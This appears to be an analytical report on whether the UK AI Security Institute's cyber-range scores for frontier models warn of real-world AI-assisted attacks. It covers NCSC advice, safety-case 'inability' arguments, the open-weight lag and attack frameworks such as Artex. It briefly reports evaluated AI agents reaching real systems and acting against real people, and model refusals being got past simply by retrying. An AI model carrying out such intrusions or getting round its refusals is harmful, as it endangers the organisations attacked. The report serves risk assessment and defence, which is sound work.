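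The result is also relevant to OpenAI's own safety rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its framework, if it meets either of two conditions. The first concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. The second is that the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says Zero Energy supports the rating under the second condition. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if "hardened" covers widely different levels of protection, since Zero Energy lacked some protections and had no defenders, and so was not at the highest level.

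### How the NCSC read the result

The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main points. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

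"Step change" fairly describes the results on the range. A model from July failed every attempt, and two models released by November succeeded in every completed run on the same network. The advice to redo old risk assessments is also reasonable, because no public model could finish even The Last Ones until April.

The NCSC wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards. This is a sensible inference, because many real networks are probably easier to attack than Zero Energy. But AISI did not test a sample of real networks, and "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%. The NCSC added that such attacks would probably be detectable. Irregular's evasion scores give that claim some support, but Zero Energy provides no evidence for or against it.

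The NCSC's practical advice fits the test less closely. Its first priority is for organisations to take equipment off the internet if it does not need to be there, and to patch the rest within hours. The router mistake let the models bypass the internet-facing equipment in Zero Energy, so the case for this advice rests on what security experts already knew about how attackers get in. The advice is still good, though the NCSC acknowledges that it is not new. The test does support preparing for an intruder who is already inside, through tighter control of administrator accounts and rehearsed plans for responding to an attack, both of which the NCSC lists under its other priorities.

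The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on AISI's finding that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November, they would catch up between mid-March and mid-May, so the NCSC's forecast allows for a longer delay. However, AISI's published comparison used separate hacking tasks rather than whole attacks. If whole attacks depend on small differences in reliability, an open-weight model could match Astra on those tasks but keep failing on Zero Energy for some time.

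## Do rising scores give early warning of real attacks?

A hacking score measures what a model does in a test. For rising scores to give early warning of more attacks, several other conditions must hold, and AISI vouches for only some of them.

| Condition | AISI's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model can do the same things outside the test | Open, at least for well-defended networks |
| Attackers can get the model, or one as good | Likely, after a delay that AISI has estimated |
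| The model gives attackers something they lacked | Mostly unmeasured, because the tests run the model alone |
| Defenders do not make up the difference | Open, since AI can strengthen both sides |
| Harm rises as a result | A "growing potential", with no forecast of how much or exactly when |

The phrase "growing potential" comes from AISI's May 2026 post on time horizons, which also calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact". This is a cautious claim, and a year with few attacks would not have disproved it. But AISI added that British organisations would have to deal with the risks "in the coming months", which is specific enough to compare with events.

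Some evidence suggests that the ability carries over to real systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. AISI's own agents had also acted against real people. These incidents show that models can get into some weak real systems, but not whether they can get into well-defended ones.

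### What a low score can show and a high score cannot

In November 2024 AISI helped to write a detailed account of how test results bear on risk, but its purpose was to show that a model is *not* dangerous. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out a template for a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the nuclear and aviation industries use to justify a risk. The team came from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. A developer using the template argues in three steps:

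1. The developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Only the easiest risk models need testing, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. The developer chooses CTFs that stand in for the skills involved and sets a threshold, such as the score of a cybersecurity apprentice.
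3. The developer runs the tests, with enough effort to bring out the model's full ability, and shows that it cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

According to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who cites test results as evidence that a model is safe is implicitly relying on this argument.

The argument works because a model that really cannot help anyone break into a computer is no threat, however determined the attackers or weak the defences. A high score removes one reason for thinking a model safe, but it does not show that harm will follow, because that depends on all the other conditions in the table.

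AISI wrote that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, and that developers would then have to rely on safeguards too. The strongest models are now well past that point, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra shows. AISI's scores can no longer offer reassurance about such models, so they must now be used to warn of risk, which is harder.

Goemans and colleagues also listed ways the argument could fail, some of which weaken a warning just as much. Researchers have to compare people working with and without a model to find out whether it gives attackers something they lacked. They concede that reliable data from such comparisons is scarce, and that volunteers in an experiment may not behave like criminals. Nobody can write a test in advance for entirely new kinds of attack, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Harm could spread faster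 than monitoring can detect it, especially from an open-weight model, which its developer cannot withdraw.

### Critics of cyber evaluations

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at the technology company Cisco, make the best-developed criticism in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that besides measuring what a model can do, a risk assessment has to estimate how often attackers will use that ability and how much damage they will do with it. They expect attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. Their criticism covers cyber evaluations in general, and they mention AISI only in passing.

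Their most persuasive example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. From November 2022, ChatGPT could write fluent emails, but the FBI found no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If losing free domains made that much difference, writing the emails was probably not what had been limiting phishing. A test of email writing would have given a false alarm, or at best a very early one, because attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the technology, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept.

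Lukošiūtė and Swanda also gave three models 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask. One of the models was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AISI had tested in 2024. The models answered at least 90% of the questions and were right between 33% and 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques but did not enable a beginner to carry out a whole attack.

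The case for early warning is that broad testing can identify the abilities likely to become dangerous first. Some critics acknowledge this but reply that researchers cannot build defences against everything and need some way to choose. This is a good argument about priorities, but it does not show that early warning fails.

AISI concedes Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main point when it calls its tests an imperfect measure of impact. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), AISI measures what models can do, while the NCSC assesses what attackers do, drawing partly on classified intelligence. This division of work provides part of what Lukošiūtė and Swanda want, but AISI's scores still come without an estimate of how likely attackers are to use the abilities being tested.

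Other researchers think that tests understate the danger. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues argue that most audits of advanced models ignore how much attackers can improve an agent. An attacker can usually tell whether a hack has worked and can make money from it, so has both the means and the incentive to keep refining the agent. This is also a criticism of audits in general, but AISI largely agrees with it, since it describes its own results as a lower bound. Underestimating the danger is a serious fault in an early warning because it delays the warning. The 2024 template says that, to cover skilled attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the gains tail off. AISI's routine tests stop short of that, partly because it often cannot fine-tune the models.

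Irregular, which worked with AISI on token budgets, criticises the industry's tests but has a commercial interest, because AI companies use its own evaluations. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes tests of single tasks as useful but insufficient, and its *CyScenarioBench* reports that leading models are nearing the maximum score on existing benchmarks. AISI's ranges address both criticisms, although the Astra models have already reached the maximum score on the hardest range.

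The other complaint is that success rates don't reflect the cost of an attack. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that if this cost falls from $100,000 to $1,000, the threat has grown even if the success rate is unchanged. On Zero Energy, for example, the two Astra models differed in cost but not in success rate. AISI published those costs, but its main trend tracks the length of tasks rather than the cost of completing them.

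### How much time does the open-weight gap give?

The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them and fix the model's safeguards. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards and run it privately. AISI therefore measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and describes this gap as "preparation time" for defenders.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from separate hacking tasks. The seven-month figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gave the same estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. But on The Last Ones, one of the ranges,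 DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking, so its gap on that range was more than seven months.

Price and safeguards were not much of an obstacle. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals by trying again.

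A rough formula for the warning time that a published score gives is:

warning time = G + A − R

G is the number of months an open-weight model takes to catch up with a closed one, A is the number of months attackers take to put the open model to use, and R is the number of months between the closed model's release and AISI publishing its score. If attackers take three months and AISI publishes on the day of release, a G of six to ten months gives nine to 13 months of warning, and a G of four to seven gives seven to ten. Attackers who can get into a closed model illegally do not have to wait for an open one, so G is zero for them and the warning shrinks to three months.

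AISI also made its estimate before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and it declined to predict whether open-weight developers would catch up with those models as quickly. If they did, open-weight equivalents would have appeared between August and November 2026.

### Can defenders use the time?

Defenders had some early success. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The British government also tried advanced models on its own networks in a pilot called Project DROMOS, which found hundreds of potential security problems,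 some critical.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. As Martin summarises his argument, an attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, which suits automation, and loses little when one fails. Defenders often have no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each action, which slows defenders down.

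The NCSC's annual review, published in November, concludes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can change them, though this depends on investment and disciplined use of AI. The two views are compatible if the advantage takes time to build, but then how early the warning comes matters a great deal.

### The warnings and what followed

The first warning was muted in CIR Magazine's coverage of the Trends Report, which AISI published in December 2025. The article, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, led with the progress on safeguards, though it also mentioned their remaining weaknesses. A company director who read only that article would have had little reason to act quickly.

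In April 2026, in the week that AISI reported on Mythos Preview, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis wrote an open letter telling companies to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The letter cited AISI's assessment that AI's offensive cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, thought this figure should make every business leader stop and think.

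AISI's February estimate was that the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, which multiplies it by just under six over a year. Doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. Both figures describe the length of the tasks, and AISI has not shown that the danger to a company doubles when task length does.

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said.

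For a while, attacks did not seem to follow rising scores. Martin reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in patches, and on 3 November reported much the same about the exploitation of vulnerabilities. That same day, Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC considered China the best equipped to attack such infrastructure with AI.

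On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using agentic frameworks, software that lets a model carry out an attack. Developers had originally written these frameworks for authorised security testing, but attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

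The attacks were not sophisticated. The NCSC said they exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. The frameworks let attackers work quickly, thoroughly and at low cost. This is close to the general expectation in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would change how fast and how widely attackers operate, but not what they want. It also fits three of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's four reasons for adopting a tool (cost, scale and ease of use), but not the fourth, avoiding detection.

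The statements from early and late November can both be true. Attackers may have used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, so AI-assisted attacks rose without a matching rise in the total. Or the total may have risen, but reports took weeks to reach the NCSC. In the first case, AI would have changed how people attack but not yet how much harm they do. Martin's article gives no figures for the rise, so its size is unclear.

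### Did the scores predict the rise?

The order of events is consistent with AISI's evaluations being a leading indicator. In May, AISI wrote about risks in the coming months. The Five Eyes said much the same in June, and AI-assisted attacks began to rise in September. Cheap open-weight models played a part, which is consistent with AISI's concern about them.

But this is only one episode, and the scores had been rising since 2023, so they would have risen before any wave of attacks after that. To predict this wave, AISI would have had to name a score at which it expected attacks to increase, and it did not. It has had trouble predicting even the scores, and repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026, according to Thesis9.

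The type of attack is also a problem. A model that could finish The Last Ones alarmed ministers in April. AISI estimates that the test would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested by July, stalled on average at around step 11 of 32. Stronger open-weight models may have followed over the summer, and some attackers had access to closed models. Still, searching many organisations for known weaknesses probably takes much less skill than completing an attack like The Last Ones. If so, the modest scores of 2025 may have been more relevant to the autumn attacks than the high scores of April.

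The warnings could still have been right despite the quiet summer, because people can act on a warning and prevent the attacks it predicts. Some of the record patching may have closed holes that attackers would otherwise have used.

Better attack software is another possible explanation for the rise. AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold, so a new framework could make attackers much more effective without changing any of AISI's scores. The NCSC's account gives the frameworks a central role, which makes this explanation a strong candidate. But a framework's effectiveness depends on the model running it. Artex would probably have achieved little with the much weaker models of 2023, so better software and better models probably both contributed.

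Attacks could also rise without any model improving if a new black market gave attackers access to models that were already available to paying customers. How much this resold access contributed depends on the split between resold and open-weight models, which the NCSC has not reported.

Better detection and reporting could also explain part of the rise. After months of official warnings, security teams had more reason to look for signs of AI, and the frameworks leave many of them. But this is unlikely to account for the whole increase, because the NCSC named six different frameworks and described incidents across multiple sectors.
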